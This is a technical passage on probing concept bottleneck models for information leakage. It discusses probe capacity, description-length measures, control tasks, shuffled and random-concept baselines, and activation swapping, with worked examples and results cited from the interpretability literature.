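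Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the strongest probe available. For a label T and a representation R, a probe's expected cross-entropy splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(T | R) + the probe's own error

A probe's cross-entropy is never below the true conditional entropy, so a lower cross-entropy is always a closer estimate, however complicated the probe. On this information-theoretic view, there is also no difference between a strong probe having "just learned the task" and revealing what the representation encodes. On the hand-made code, this argument favours the decision tree.

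But their argument also implies that if every input has its own distinct representation, the representation holds all the information in the input. They prove this for language models, and it would also hold for a single concept score if no two photographs had exactly the same score. A probe with unlimited capacity could then match each score to its photograph and look up any label. Testing on new photographs prevents this, because a lookup table is useless there unless photographs with similar scores tend to share the label. A strong probe tested this way therefore measures regularities that carry over to new data, which is more useful than measuring all the information present.

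Even the strongest available probe can miss information. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 networks with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. In six of eleven languages, BERT, a model that uses the whole sentence as context, seemed to carry less information about parts of speech than fixed word vectors did. The shortfall reached 0.13 bits in Turkish. Their theory rules this out, so the probes must have missed some information.

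In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defend the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learned the task. They also find that the two sides' methods for choosing a probe have the same error, apart from irrelevant terms, and usually agree in practice. The dispute therefore affects what a tester may conclude more than which probe to pick.

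A compromise is to allow any probe but penalize its complexity. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice has the representations and labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because it predicts most of the labels, but Bob also needs the probe, so a more complex one adds to the message's length.

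They measure the total cost in two ways. The variational code adds the cost of sending the probe's weights, which is lower for weights that need little precision. The online code never sends the probe. Alice sends a first block of labels without any prediction, both of them train the same probe on it, and they use that probe to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. With K classes and blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the length is

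L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their representations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. Some invented results for two yes/no labels show what this adds to an ordinary probe:

| Photographs already sent | Photographs in next block | Loss per photograph, label A | Loss per photograph, label B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 250 | 250 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
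| 500 | 500 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total length in bits | | 2,125 | 2,575 |

Both probes end with a loss of 0.40 bits, but label B takes 450 more bits because its probe needs more examples to reach that loss. The hidden concepts in the hand-made code differ in the same way. Suppose a probe gives each example the label of the closest score it has already seen. The first hidden concept has four stretches of scores where the label is constant, and the probe needs about 8 examples on average to see one from each. The fourth has 32 such stretches, so the probe needs about 130.

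Voita and Titov tested the idea on the word-embedding layer of ELMo. A probe with two hidden layers predicted real parts of speech with 93.7% accuracy and labels assigned to words at random, which it could only memorise, with 96.3%. The online code was 173,000 bits long for the real labels and 302,000 for the random ones. Accuracy was higher on the random labels for eight of ten probe designs, but the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten. The variational method also removes unneeded neurons from the probe. It left 33 to 75 neurons in each hidden layer for real labels and 137 to 481 for random ones.

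For a bottleneck, a tester can calculate the online code length once from the true concepts alone and once from the concepts and activations together. The first length minus the second is the number of bits the activations save, after subtracting the bits needed to learn to use them. This difference can be negative even when information has leaked, because on a small dataset learning to use the activations may take more bits than they save. With a million photographs, a few hundred bits for learning would hardly matter. Description length is therefore a good measure of how accessible a leak is, but it is not enough on its own to rule leakage out.

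### Matching the probe to the question

How much capacity to give the probe depends on whose access to the information matters. The probe should have the same design as the task head if the tester wants to know what the model itself could use, but should be as strong as the data allow if the tester wants to know what anyone with access to the scores could recover.

Pimentel and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that a probe should have exactly the same architecture as the component that receives the representation. They built one like an attention head, the part of a language model that combines information from different words, and trained it to predict the grammatical structure of sentences. English sentences held an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their structure, of which the probe could extract up to 28.0 from BERT. A more restricted probe, similar to those in earlier work,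 extracted only 23. The restricted probe would have understated how much information the model could use, although the model may actually use less than it could.

In a CBM, a probe that matches the task head in capacity is a copy of the head with fresh weights and a new output for the target label. If the head is linear, so is the probe. But Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues mostly used heads with two hidden layers of 64 units in their dSprites models, and a linear probe could miss much of the information such a head can use.

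Even for a linear head, a linear probe with a yes/no target may be too weak. Suppose a linear layer receives one score from the hand-made code and has 32 outputs, one per slice. For a score s, it can give slice k, whose midpoint is sₖ, the value

λ(2sₖs − sₖ²)

This equals −λ(s − sₖ)² plus a term that is the same for every slice, so the slice with the nearest midpoint always has the largest value. With a large enough λ, the layer identifies every slice, and therefore all five concepts, with near certainty. With a yes/no output for the fourth hidden concept, the same kind of layer is right at most 53.1% of the time. A species classifier with 200 outputs has similar flexibility to the layer that identifies slices. A tester can account for this by having the probe predict combinations, such as species and background together.

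How information got into the layer also matters. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that a task head too simple for its task can cause leakage, because joint training puts extra information into the concept activations to make up for the head's limits. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found this with two logit models that differed only in head size. The model with the smaller head was about as accurate on the concepts but had much higher impurity scores. Interventions made its predictions worse but improved the other model's.

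Information that training added to the activations for the head to use must be in a form the head can use, so a probe of the same type as the head has a good chance of finding it. Information left over from the input need not be in such a form. In the stacked clusters that Lockhart and colleagues built, for example, the label alternates along a single score, so no single threshold on that score separates the classes. Probes for nuisance variables irrelevant to the task should therefore usually be nonlinear, even when the task head is linear.

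### Few units and many units

There is little reason to use only a linear probe on a single concept score, because nonlinear probes of one score need little compute or data. A network with one input and 32 hidden units has only 97 parameters, and a few thousand photographs are enough to estimate how often a label occurs in each of a hundred narrow ranges of the score.

Even so, a larger probe may not extract more information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues concluded that the OIS's probes need no fine-tuning because the score levelled off at 32 hidden units on dSprites. But on the hand-made code, probes with 32 units missed most of the information. A plateau may therefore mean that the same problem limits probes of every size, such as too little training or input differences too small for them to detect.

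With hundreds of units, even a linear probe can recover a lot of information. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept list with 2,500 random strings of letters. Each unit approximated a vision-language model's similarity score between the photograph and one string. A linear classifier on these units still identified more than 85% of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the original image features.

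The strings had no useful meaning, but the concept encoder was linear too. If f(x) stands for the image features, W_c for the encoder and W_f for the classifier, the output is

W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x)

which is a single linear classifier on the image features. At most 99 directions in those features matter to a linear classifier with 100 classes. As long as the concept layer preserves them, W_f can undo whatever W_c did, and 2,500 units leave plenty of room for that.

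When Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinear step inside the encoder, accuracy with random strings was about 25 percentage points lower than with relevant concepts. They take this as evidence that predictions now depend on the concepts. But their classifier was still linear, so the random-string units may have held just as much information as before in a form it couldn't use. Testing for this requires a nonlinear probe.

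Saralajew and colleagues checked their linear probes on CUB by applying the same kind of probe to an embedding model's concept vectors and comparing it with the model's task head. When they trained on labels for individual photographs, the probe identified 68.6% of species and the head 67.5%. With one set of labels per species, the figures were 75.0% and 76.9%. They conclude that the probe was not the limiting factor in their experiments.

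The check shows that a linear probe is adequate for the vectors, but the scores may encode information differently, and one of the paper's results suggests they do. In the model that scored concepts from small image patches, the probe identified 42.8% of species from the continuous scores and 46.0% from the rounded ones. Rounding can't add information, so the linear probe must have missed some of what the continuous scores held.

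This doesn't weaken the main finding, that an ordinary CBM's scores identify species better than the true annotations do, because a stronger probe on the scores could only have widened the gap. A weak classifier is also unlikely to explain the low figure for the annotations, since a linear classifier, a neural network and XGBoost all stayed below 40%.

Claims that leakage is low are more fragile. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) edits representations to remove a chosen concept and uses a linear probe to select models. It then tests the selected models with a nonlinear probe and with a separate linear probe for each class of the task. On a dataset of short biographies, most methods met the leakage limit under the original linear probe but still leaked heavily within classes, so the paper restricts its main claim to linear leakage.

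### Which classifiers work in practice

Makonnen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on which classifier to use for measuring leakage. They generated datasets of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 examples with 50 or 200 concepts, two levels of noise, and 500 or 2,500 input features. In each setting, they varied the leakage over 30 levels and averaged five runs per level. They measured it with XGBoost, a neural network with one hidden layer, and a random forest, which averages many separately trained decision trees.

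XGBoost was the most stable of the three and rarely produced negative estimates, while the network became erratic as the noise increased. The random forest did worst. Its estimates were often negative, and in the noisier or smaller datasets they barely changed with the true leakage.

Makonnen and colleagues knew which datasets leaked more but did not compare the estimates with exact values in bits. XGBoost's advantage was therefore in ranking the datasets, and its estimates could still all be too low. They also left the classifiers mostly at default settings, with 20 training passes for the network, so a carefully tuned network might do better. In the smallest datasets, the larger classifier could have 400 inputs but only 350 training examples and 75 test examples, so probably no method would work well there.

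Boosted trees are also worth including because they depend on the order of the values, not their size, so they can separate a slice 0.003 wide as easily as one 100 times wider. A neural network would need very large weights to do the same, unless the tester rescales the scores first. But trees are inefficient at detecting a small difference between two scores that rise and fall together, which a linear probe can find at once, so it makes sense to try both trees and a linear probe.

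### A ladder of probes

Since no single probe answers every question, a tester can train a series of increasingly flexible ones and report them all:

1. Divide the photographs into a training set, a tuning set and a test set.
2. Use the tuning set to choose the baseline classifier, which predicts the target label from the true concepts alone.
3. Give every probe the true concepts, the activations and the baseline's prediction, expressed as log-odds. For the training photographs, take these predictions from copies of the baseline that did not train on them.
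4. Rescale each score by subtracting its mean among training photographs with the same true concept value and dividing by its spread.
5. Train a linear probe, a copy of the task head, a network with one or two hidden layers, and boosted trees. For a single unit, add a table of label frequencies in narrow ranges of the score.
6. Choose the settings for each probe on the tuning set, then measure its loss once on the test set.
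7. Repeat the training with an eighth, a quarter and half of the data to obtain a learning curve.

Giving a weak probe the baseline's prediction prevents its gain from including combinations of the true concepts that it could not compute alone. In the earlier diving-bird example, the two true concepts determine the label, so the gain would correctly be zero.

Separate tuning data matter more as the number of probes tried increases. Suppose a tester tries 50 worthless probes on a yes/no label, using the same 500 photographs to choose the best one and to report its accuracy. Each probe's accuracy will be about 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 55% by luck. The baseline also needs as thorough a search as the probes, or the difference between them will partly reflect the probes' extra tuning.

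The pattern of results is more informative than any single figure:

| Pattern | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The linear probe gains and stronger probes add little | The information is in a simple form that even a linear task head could use |
| The linear probe gains nothing but stronger probes do | The information is there, but a linear head could make little direct use of it |
| Only the trees gain | The information is in fine differences between scores, or the network needs better scaling or training |
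| The copy of the task head gains less than a simpler probe | The copy is poorly trained or overfitted |
| Stronger probes do worse than the linear one | They are overfitting, so the linear result is the better estimate |
| The gain is still rising with the full training set | The estimate is too low, and more data would probably raise it |
| No probe gains and the learning curves are flat | These probes found no leakage of this label |

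If the rows support different conclusions, the largest gain on the test set is usually the best estimate of what someone with the scores could recover, provided it exceeds the variation between training runs. The result for the copy of the task head indicates what the model itself could do with the information.

Before trusting the last row, a tester can run the whole ladder on the hand-made code, using as many examples as the real test will have. A short script can generate this code, and the correct answer is one bit for each hidden concept. If the strongest probe finds the first two hidden concepts but not the last two, the same ladder could easily miss equally fine detail in a real bottleneck.

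## Control tasks and other checks on the probe

A flexible probe can predict a label from other information that correlates with it. Suppose no unit is named for leg colour, but the concept scores are distinctive enough to identify most species. A probe could learn from its training photographs which species have yellow legs, then use the species to predict leg colour in the test photographs. It would be accurate even if the encoder had never responded to legs.

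### Random labels for words

A probe on a language model can also score well by memorising words, since most words nearly always have the same part of speech. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure how accurate a probe can be through memorising alone. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. If "dog" drew the tag for prepositions, it counted as a preposition in every sentence. Because the tags are random, the probe can predict them only by identifying each word from its representation and learning its tag. At best, it correctly tags every test word that also occurred in the training data and guesses the others.

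Hewitt and Liang call this a control task. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They measured it on the first layer of ELMo above the word embeddings:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
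| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the probe improved accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The small improvement on the real tags may therefore come from better memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on fewer sentences and using weight decay, which penalises large weights, also increased selectivity, but each worked only at certain settings.

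Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably help on this task, and neither did stopping the training early. Both are standard ways to reduce overfitting, where a probe learns patterns that fail on new data, but a memorised tag still works on new sentences that contain the same word.

### Does selectivity measure information?

Pimentel and colleagues, who recommend using the strongest probe available, object to choosing probes by selectivity. They point out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained parameters, which returns the tag a word had in the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing for selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, and they see no reason to penalise memorising, which is a large part of knowing a language.

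They are right about information. If the activations identify the word and the word determines the tag, the activations carry information about the tag, however the probe extracts it. Selectivity also can't be a property of the layer alone, because in the table it ranges from 4.1 to 33.0 on the same activations.

Selectivity also depends on the representations being probed. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran a part-of-speech control task on the language model GPT-2. A small neural network predicted the random tags with 69.6% accuracy from the trained model and 45.7% from a copy with randomly reset weights. A linear probe reached 48.8% and 35.8%. Training GPT-2 can't have taught it the random tags, but it probably made the words easier to identify. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe is powerful or that the layer makes word identity easy to read.

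Zhu and Rudzicz reply that a tester still needs some control, because a low loss could come from either an informative representation or a probe that has learned the task well. Pimentel and colleagues accept the need for a baseline but prefer to change the representation rather than the labels. For example, they replace BERT's representation of a word in its sentence with a fixed vector for that word. In English, this raised the remaining uncertainty about the part of speech from 0.23 to 0.39 bits, so the sentence context added an estimated 0.16 bits of information.

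Zhu and Rudzicz's evidence that the two kinds of control usually agree is not very convincing. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French. They consider these correlations high because measuring the same control by accuracy and by cross-entropy gives correlations of at most 0.18. But with correlations this low, a probe that ranks near the top on one control could rank almost anywhere on the other.

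Selectivity is still useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether a probe could have reached its accuracy by recognising the word. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* gives the example of a camera, whose images we can train a network to classify without concluding that the camera has learned to classify. Before reporting that a concept layer represents leg colour, a tester has to rule out a similar mistake.

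### A control task for photographs

Many image datasets contain groups whose members appear in both the training and test data, although individual photographs do not recur in identical form as words do. In CUB, the groups are the 200 species, with about 59 photographs each. A tester can give each species a random yes/no label and apply it to all of its photographs.

Suppose the layer lets a probe identify the species in 75% of the test photographs, and the probe guesses on the rest. (This is close to the 72% that Saralajew and colleagues measured for the concept scores of one CBM.) Its accuracy on the control task is then

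0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 50% = 87.5%

Now suppose the same kind of probe predicts a withheld attribute with 88% accuracy but has a selectivity of only half a percentage point, and every bird of a species has the same value for that attribute. We would expect this result if the layer identified species and held nothing else about the attribute.

The random labels should be positive as often as the attribute is present. If only 20 of the 200 species have yellow legs, a probe that predicts "no" whenever it can't identify the bird is right in 90% of those cases, and the control accuracy rises to 97.5%, from 87.5% with evenly split labels. An accuracy of 96% on leg colour is then lower than memorising could achieve, though it would look impressive next to 87.5%.

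A probe that uses only species identity can still have positive selectivity if it misidentifies some birds. It will usually confuse a species with a similar one, such as another gull, which probably has the same leg colour but has the same random label only half the time. If the probe gets the species wrong for 25% of birds, and the confused species share the real attribute in 80% of cases, its accuracy is 95% on the real attribute and 87.5% on the random labels, so its selectivity is 7.5 points. Selectivity close to zero is therefore good evidence that species identity could explain a result, but moderate selectivity doesn't rule it out.

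### How the CUB attributes became constant within species

This problem affects every attribute in the usual version of CUB. The original dataset has 312 attributes for each photograph, but each annotation came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert. One worker might call a belly red and another might call it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If workers had marked black wings for more than half of the crows, the researchers recorded black wings for every crow. They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least 10 species. They acknowledge that the vote overrides some real differences, such as those between males and females, young and adult birds, or visible and hidden parts.

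Majority voting also affects what the encoder learns. If a crow's wings are out of sight, the correct label is still "black wings", and the encoder can only get it right by recognising the crow. With ordinary cross-entropy, the ideal score for attribute j in photograph x is

sⱼ(x) = Σₖ P(species k | x) × aₖⱼ

where aₖⱼ is 1 if species k has the attribute and 0 otherwise. The ideal scores are an average of the species' attribute lists, weighted by how probable each species is. An encoder trained on these labels thus has good reason to encode species identity, even if it never receives a species label.

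Before choosing a control, a tester should count how many species have more than one value of the target label. If none do, the original annotations for individual photographs are worth using, although they are noisier.

### Splitting by species

When an attribute is constant within species, adding the true species to the baseline doesn't help, because the species determines the attribute and the activations can never add anything. A better test is to train the probe on photographs of 150 species and test it on the other 50. Memorising species then doesn't help, so accuracy on evenly split random labels falls to 50%. If accuracy on the withheld attribute stays near 88%, the scores contain something that correlates with the attribute across species. If it also falls to about 50%, the probe was probably just recognising species.

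The baseline classifier needs the same split as the probe. With a random split, the 112 true concept values already identify the species, so the activations can't add anything. When the test species are unseen, the classifier can only use what the named concepts imply about the attribute. Its accuracy might then be 70%, and a probe that also receives the activations could exceed that. A random split measures leakage for these 200 species, while a split by species estimates it for birds more generally.

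Testing on unseen species is much less precise than the number of photographs suggests, because a probe tends to be right or wrong about a whole species. If the probe were in effect making one random guess for each of the 50 test species, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. Repeating the test with a different 50 species each time, until every species has been tested, would reduce this to about 3.5 points. The test can also be too easy if closely related species are split between the training and test sets, so a stricter version keeps whole families together.

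For labels that vary within species, such as the background or the bird's sex, it is better to keep every species in both sets and add the true species to the baseline. The gain from the activations then measures the information they add beyond species and the named concepts. Pimentel and colleagues did something similar when they measured how much BERT adds to a fixed vector for each word.

Medical images raise the same issue, with patients in place of species. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee x-ray observations from 4,172 people, about nine per person, and kept each patient's x-rays together in the training, validation or test set. If a tester later splits the test x-rays at random to train and evaluate a probe, x-rays of the same person's knees will end up in both the probe's training and evaluation data. A probe for sex could then succeed by recognising individual knees.

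### Testing on images the encoder never saw

An encoder's concept scores are usually closer to the labels for its training images than for new images, because it was fitted to those labels. A probe trained on the scores for those training images may learn patterns that don't hold elsewhere, and testing the probe on them would measure leakage for images the encoder may have partly memorised. It is safest to train, tune and test the probe only on images the encoder wasn't trained on.

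A model may have been trained on its validation set. Koh and colleagues used validation images to choose the settings for their bird models, then retrained the models on the training and validation images together. Only the official test images, just under half of the collection, remained unseen. That leaves about 29 photographs per species for the whole probing experiment, which is another reason to prefer probes that need little data.

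Splitting by species prevents the probe from memorising species, but the encoder has still trained on all of them. To measure how the probe performs on species new to the encoder, the tester would have to train another encoder without the 50 test species.

### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the target labels among all the photographs is a quick check for errors in the procedure. Any match between a photograph and its label is then due to chance, so accuracy on the test set should be no better than always predicting the most common label. If accuracy is consistently higher, the test labels have probably leaked into the probe, for example because the tester chose the probe's settings on the test set.

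Shuffling labels across individual examples does not replace a control task. As Hewitt and Liang point out, labels drawn separately for each example have no structure, so memorising them can't help with new examples. For an attribute that is constant within species, a probe trained on such labels would score about 50%. The real probe's 88% would then look like overwhelming evidence, although species identity could explain all of it. Shuffling labels among whole species avoids this problem, because all examples of a species still share a label. Each shuffle gives a new control task with as many "yes" species as the real attribute has, and 99 shuffles show how much control accuracy varies by chance.

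### Untrained encoders

Another common control is to run the same probe on an encoder with random weights. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a small network predicted real parts of speech with 94.0% accuracy from the trained GPT-2 and 47.9% from a copy whose weights had been reset to random values. Always choosing the most common tag gave 12.6%. Random weights therefore preserve a good deal of information about the input, but training makes far more available.

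Hewitt and Liang also tested an "untrained" version of ELMo, in which they randomised the part of the network that combines words but kept the trained word embeddings. The probe with one hidden layer reached 97.1% accuracy on this version and 97.0% on ELMo's second trained layer. These similar accuracies don't show that training achieved nothing, because the probe could easily identify each word from the embeddings. Selectivity was 1.6 for the untrained version and 8.8 for the trained layer, so the probe probably relied less on word identity in the trained layer.

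For a CBM, the result also depends on which weights the tester resets. Koh and colleagues built their bird encoder from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Resetting all the weights measures how much information a network with this architecture passes on without any training. Resetting only the concept layer and keeping the ImageNet weights measures what was available before the network learned the concepts. If the probe recovers more about the background from the trained concept scores than from those of the partly reset network, training on the birds has probably made the background easier to read. If it recovers less, training has probably removed some of that information or made it harder to read, but the layer can still leak.

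### Planted signals and repeated runs

The checks so far guard against false alarms. A tester can also check whether a probe can detect leakage at all by adding a known signal directly to the concept scores. This tests the probe without involving the encoder, unlike adding a grey background to the images.

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) includes a similar test. It created scores for irrelevant concepts by truncating or squaring the original concepts' scores and adding random noise. The noise variance ranged from about 5% to 100% of the variance of the original scores. The experiment measured how often different models selected the contaminated concepts, but the same method would work for probes. Varying the transformation is useful because a linear probe may detect a truncated copy of a score but miss a squared one.

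Repeating the experiment with new random seeds also helps, but what needs repeating depends on the claim. For a claim about one released model, the tester keeps the encoder fixed and varies the probe's starting weights and the data split. A claim about a type of CBM also requires several trained encoders. The random labels should change between runs too. Zhu and Rudzicz averaged each result over four training runs but drew their control labels only once, so readers can't tell from the averages whether the draw was unusual.

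### Random concepts

Random concepts are a control for the whole bottleneck. If a model remains accurate after meaningless concepts replace its original ones, its accuracy is poor evidence that the original concepts mattered.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on handwritten 0s, 1s, 6s and 7s, where the task was to tell even digits from odd ones. To define a concept, they gave each of the 784 pixels a random weight between 0 and 1 and added up the weighted pixel values. An image had the concept if its total fell on one side of a random cut-off. They trained an encoder on these labels, then trained a second network to predict parity from the encoder's probabilities. Over ten runs, average accuracy rose with the number of concepts towards the 99% that a similar network achieved from the pixels. Yes/no values also became more useful with more concepts, but the probabilities always did better.

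Because the sums behind these concepts have no negative weights, each one mostly measures how much ink the digit contains, and a 0 usually has more ink than a 1. Even the concepts' true values therefore help predict parity, so the baseline accuracy is above 50%. Only the accuracy gained by using the probabilities instead of the true values counts as leakage.

In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) used random phrases from a dictionary as concepts. In the models they studied, each concept score is CLIP's similarity between an image and a phrase, and only a linear classifier on those scores is trained. The table compares the random phrases with concepts that a language model wrote for the task, and with a linear classifier on CLIP's image features.

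| Dataset | Number of concepts | Random phrases | Task-specific concepts | Image features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |

On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, choosing sensible concepts made a difference of less than 2 percentage points. It helped much more with the bird species, perhaps because they differ in details that a few hundred arbitrary phrases don't capture well.

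Wang and Paschke summarise the comparison as a relative gain:

(accuracy with meaningful concepts − accuracy with random concepts) / accuracy with random concepts

Meaningful concepts give a gain of 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 24.7% on CUB, partly because CUB has more room for improvement. The classifier on the image features sets a rough ceiling, which limits the gain to about 6% on CIFAR-10 and 37% on CUB. Meaningful concepts achieved 32% of the possible gain on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CUB.

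A model can also score well on this measure by doing badly with random concepts. Wang and Paschke's own model arranges the concepts in a decision tree, so that each decision uses only some of them. Its relative gain on CIFAR-10 was 19.8%. Its accuracy with meaningful concepts was 91.6%, hardly better than the flat model's, but its accuracy with random ones fell to 76.5%. This is good evidence that the tree depends more on which concepts it receives, but it doesn't show that the meaningful concepts' scores contain less information about, for example, the background.

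*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses random concepts as a worst case in a different test, which removes the most important concepts and treats a slow loss of accuracy as a sign of leakage. The model with random concepts lost accuracy most slowly. But accuracy could also fall slowly in a model without leakage if its concepts overlap, since "black wings" and "dark back" can partly stand in for each other.

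To give the probe a baseline, the tester can measure how well the scores of 112 random concepts predict the background, then do the same for the 112 named concepts. If the results are similar, the named layer hides the background no better than an arbitrary layer of the same width.

### Is a hard model a true zero?

A real model that leaks nothing would let a tester check whether a probe correctly finds nothing. Researchers often use a hard model for this purpose, but they disagree about whether it is free of leakage.

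Parisini and colleagues' definition determines the answer in advance for hard, independently trained models. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's definition does too if the hard values are the model's own rounded predictions.

Experiments by Lockhart and colleagues support this view. When the concepts were useless for the task, hard scores brought accuracy down to chance. So did averaging hard predictions over several runs of the network, each with different units switched off at random. Averaging soft predictions in this way still leaked information.

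Mahinpei and colleagues are more doubtful. Yes/no values succeeded in their random-concept experiment, and they take this as a sign that leakage may occur in any form of concept representation. But they seem to have used the true values of those concepts. If so, the result concerns the information in the concepts themselves, not leakage as defined here.

A better reason for doubt is that a hard model's mistakes can depend on the target label. In the webbed-feet collection, 10% of the photographs show a bird without webbed feet against water. Suppose a hard unit wrongly gives "yes" for half of these and is right about every other photograph. Its concept accuracy is 95%, but it gives "yes" for a bird without webbed feet only when the background is water. The unit leaks 0.13 bits about the background, compared with 0.72 bits for the soft scores in the original example.

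Real models may behave similarly. In Saralajew and colleagues' patch-based CBM, even the rounded scores identified species better than the annotators' attributes did. Errors in the annotations may explain some of the difference, but it would be risky to assume that a hard layer on CUB carries no extra information. (Impurity scores can't settle the matter, since inaccurate units raise them even without leakage.)

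Lockhart and colleagues probably found no leakage from hard scores because the concepts in their artificial data were either easy to learn or entirely absent, so the encoder made few mistakes that could leak information. A hard model has zero leakage only if it makes no mistakes, or if its mistakes reveal nothing about the target label once the true concepts are known.

Espinosa Zarlenga uses a different reference, an independently trained model with sigmoid scores, and says such models are widely agreed to have very little leakage. This reference is reasonable for comparing how models respond to interventions, but it is a poor negative control for a probe on the concept layer because its soft scores can be as leaky as those of a sequentially trained model.

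A tester can build a better baseline for zero extra information by shuffling each unit's scores separately among photographs that have the same true value for that unit's concept. The shuffling is done within each of the probe's training, tuning and test sets. Each unit remains as accurate as before, but its scores no longer depend on anything in the photograph except its own concept. A probe that also receives the true concepts should then gain nothing from the shuffled scores, apart from sampling noise.

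Shuffling each unit separately does not replace the earlier shuffle among photographs with identical values for all the concepts. In the diving-bird example, separate shuffling would break the link between the "webbed feet" score and bill length, and so hide the weakness of the baseline.

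## What a successful probe shows, and whether the model uses the information

In the webbed-feet collection, the concept score reveals the background of every photograph. Whether the background affects the predictions depends on the task head. Suppose two heads for recognising ducks receive the same score s. Head A computes the logit 10s − 5, and head B computes 10s − 9.

| Photograph | Score | Probability of "duck", head A | Probability of "duck", head B |
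|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet, water behind | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Webbed feet, land behind | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| No webbed feet, water behind | 0.15 | 0.03 | below 0.01 |
| No webbed feet, land behind | 0.05 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |

Head A labels every web-footed bird a duck, while head B does so only if there is water behind the bird. A probe gives the same result in both cases because it doesn't use the head.

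Raw probe accuracy shows that a classifier can predict a label from the activations. A comparison with the true concepts shows that the activations carry information about the label beyond those concepts. Neither result shows that the task head relies on this information. To find out, a tester has to change the activations or the input and see how the predictions change.

### Information that a network does not need

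This point comes from research on language models. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks on only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which made tense useless for the task, and others on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then probed all the networks for tense, using sentences of both kinds.

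For one design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time on the networks trained only on the past tense and 82.9% on the others, compared with 50% for guessing. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. The probe can't have achieved this by memorising verbs, because its training and test sentences used different words.

Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings. When networks of the same design started from random embeddings, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A CBM whose encoder starts from an ImageNet network may likewise inherit background details.

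Inheritance isn't the whole explanation, however. In an artificial task used by Ravichander and colleagues, the network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, where it didn't affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well when the representation was smaller.

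Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a property from the representation and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes. They tested the language model BERT and found that a probe's success in predicting a property did not correlate with the property's importance for the model's task.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Swapping activations is a natural way to test whether a bottleneck's task head uses information outside the named concepts. The tester takes a photograph of a web-footed bird against land and finds a donor photograph with the same true concept values but water behind the bird. They copy the donor's "webbed feet" score into the first photograph's activations and run the frozen task head again. If the head relied only on the concept, its output should hardly change. In the duck example, the swap moves head A's probability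 by 0.02 and changes none of its predictions, but reverses every prediction head B makes about web-footed birds.

The test needs a control because scores also vary with pose, blur and lighting, so any donor will change the predictions somewhat. The tester should repeat the swap with donors that have the same background as the original photograph. Any extra change from donors with a different background is associated with the background. It may still come from something correlated with the background, such as the distance to the bird, so it makes sense to match donors on any such property the dataset records.

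Swapping one unit can miss information that the head uses from several units together, and it can create combinations of scores that the encoder never produces. Swapping the whole layer avoids both problems, but the result is the donor's own prediction, so a tester can skip the swap and compare the predictions for photographs with identical true concepts. The usual CUB labels are unsuitable for this comparison because photographs with identical concept labels all show the same species, and a perfectly accurate model would give them the same prediction however it recognised the species.

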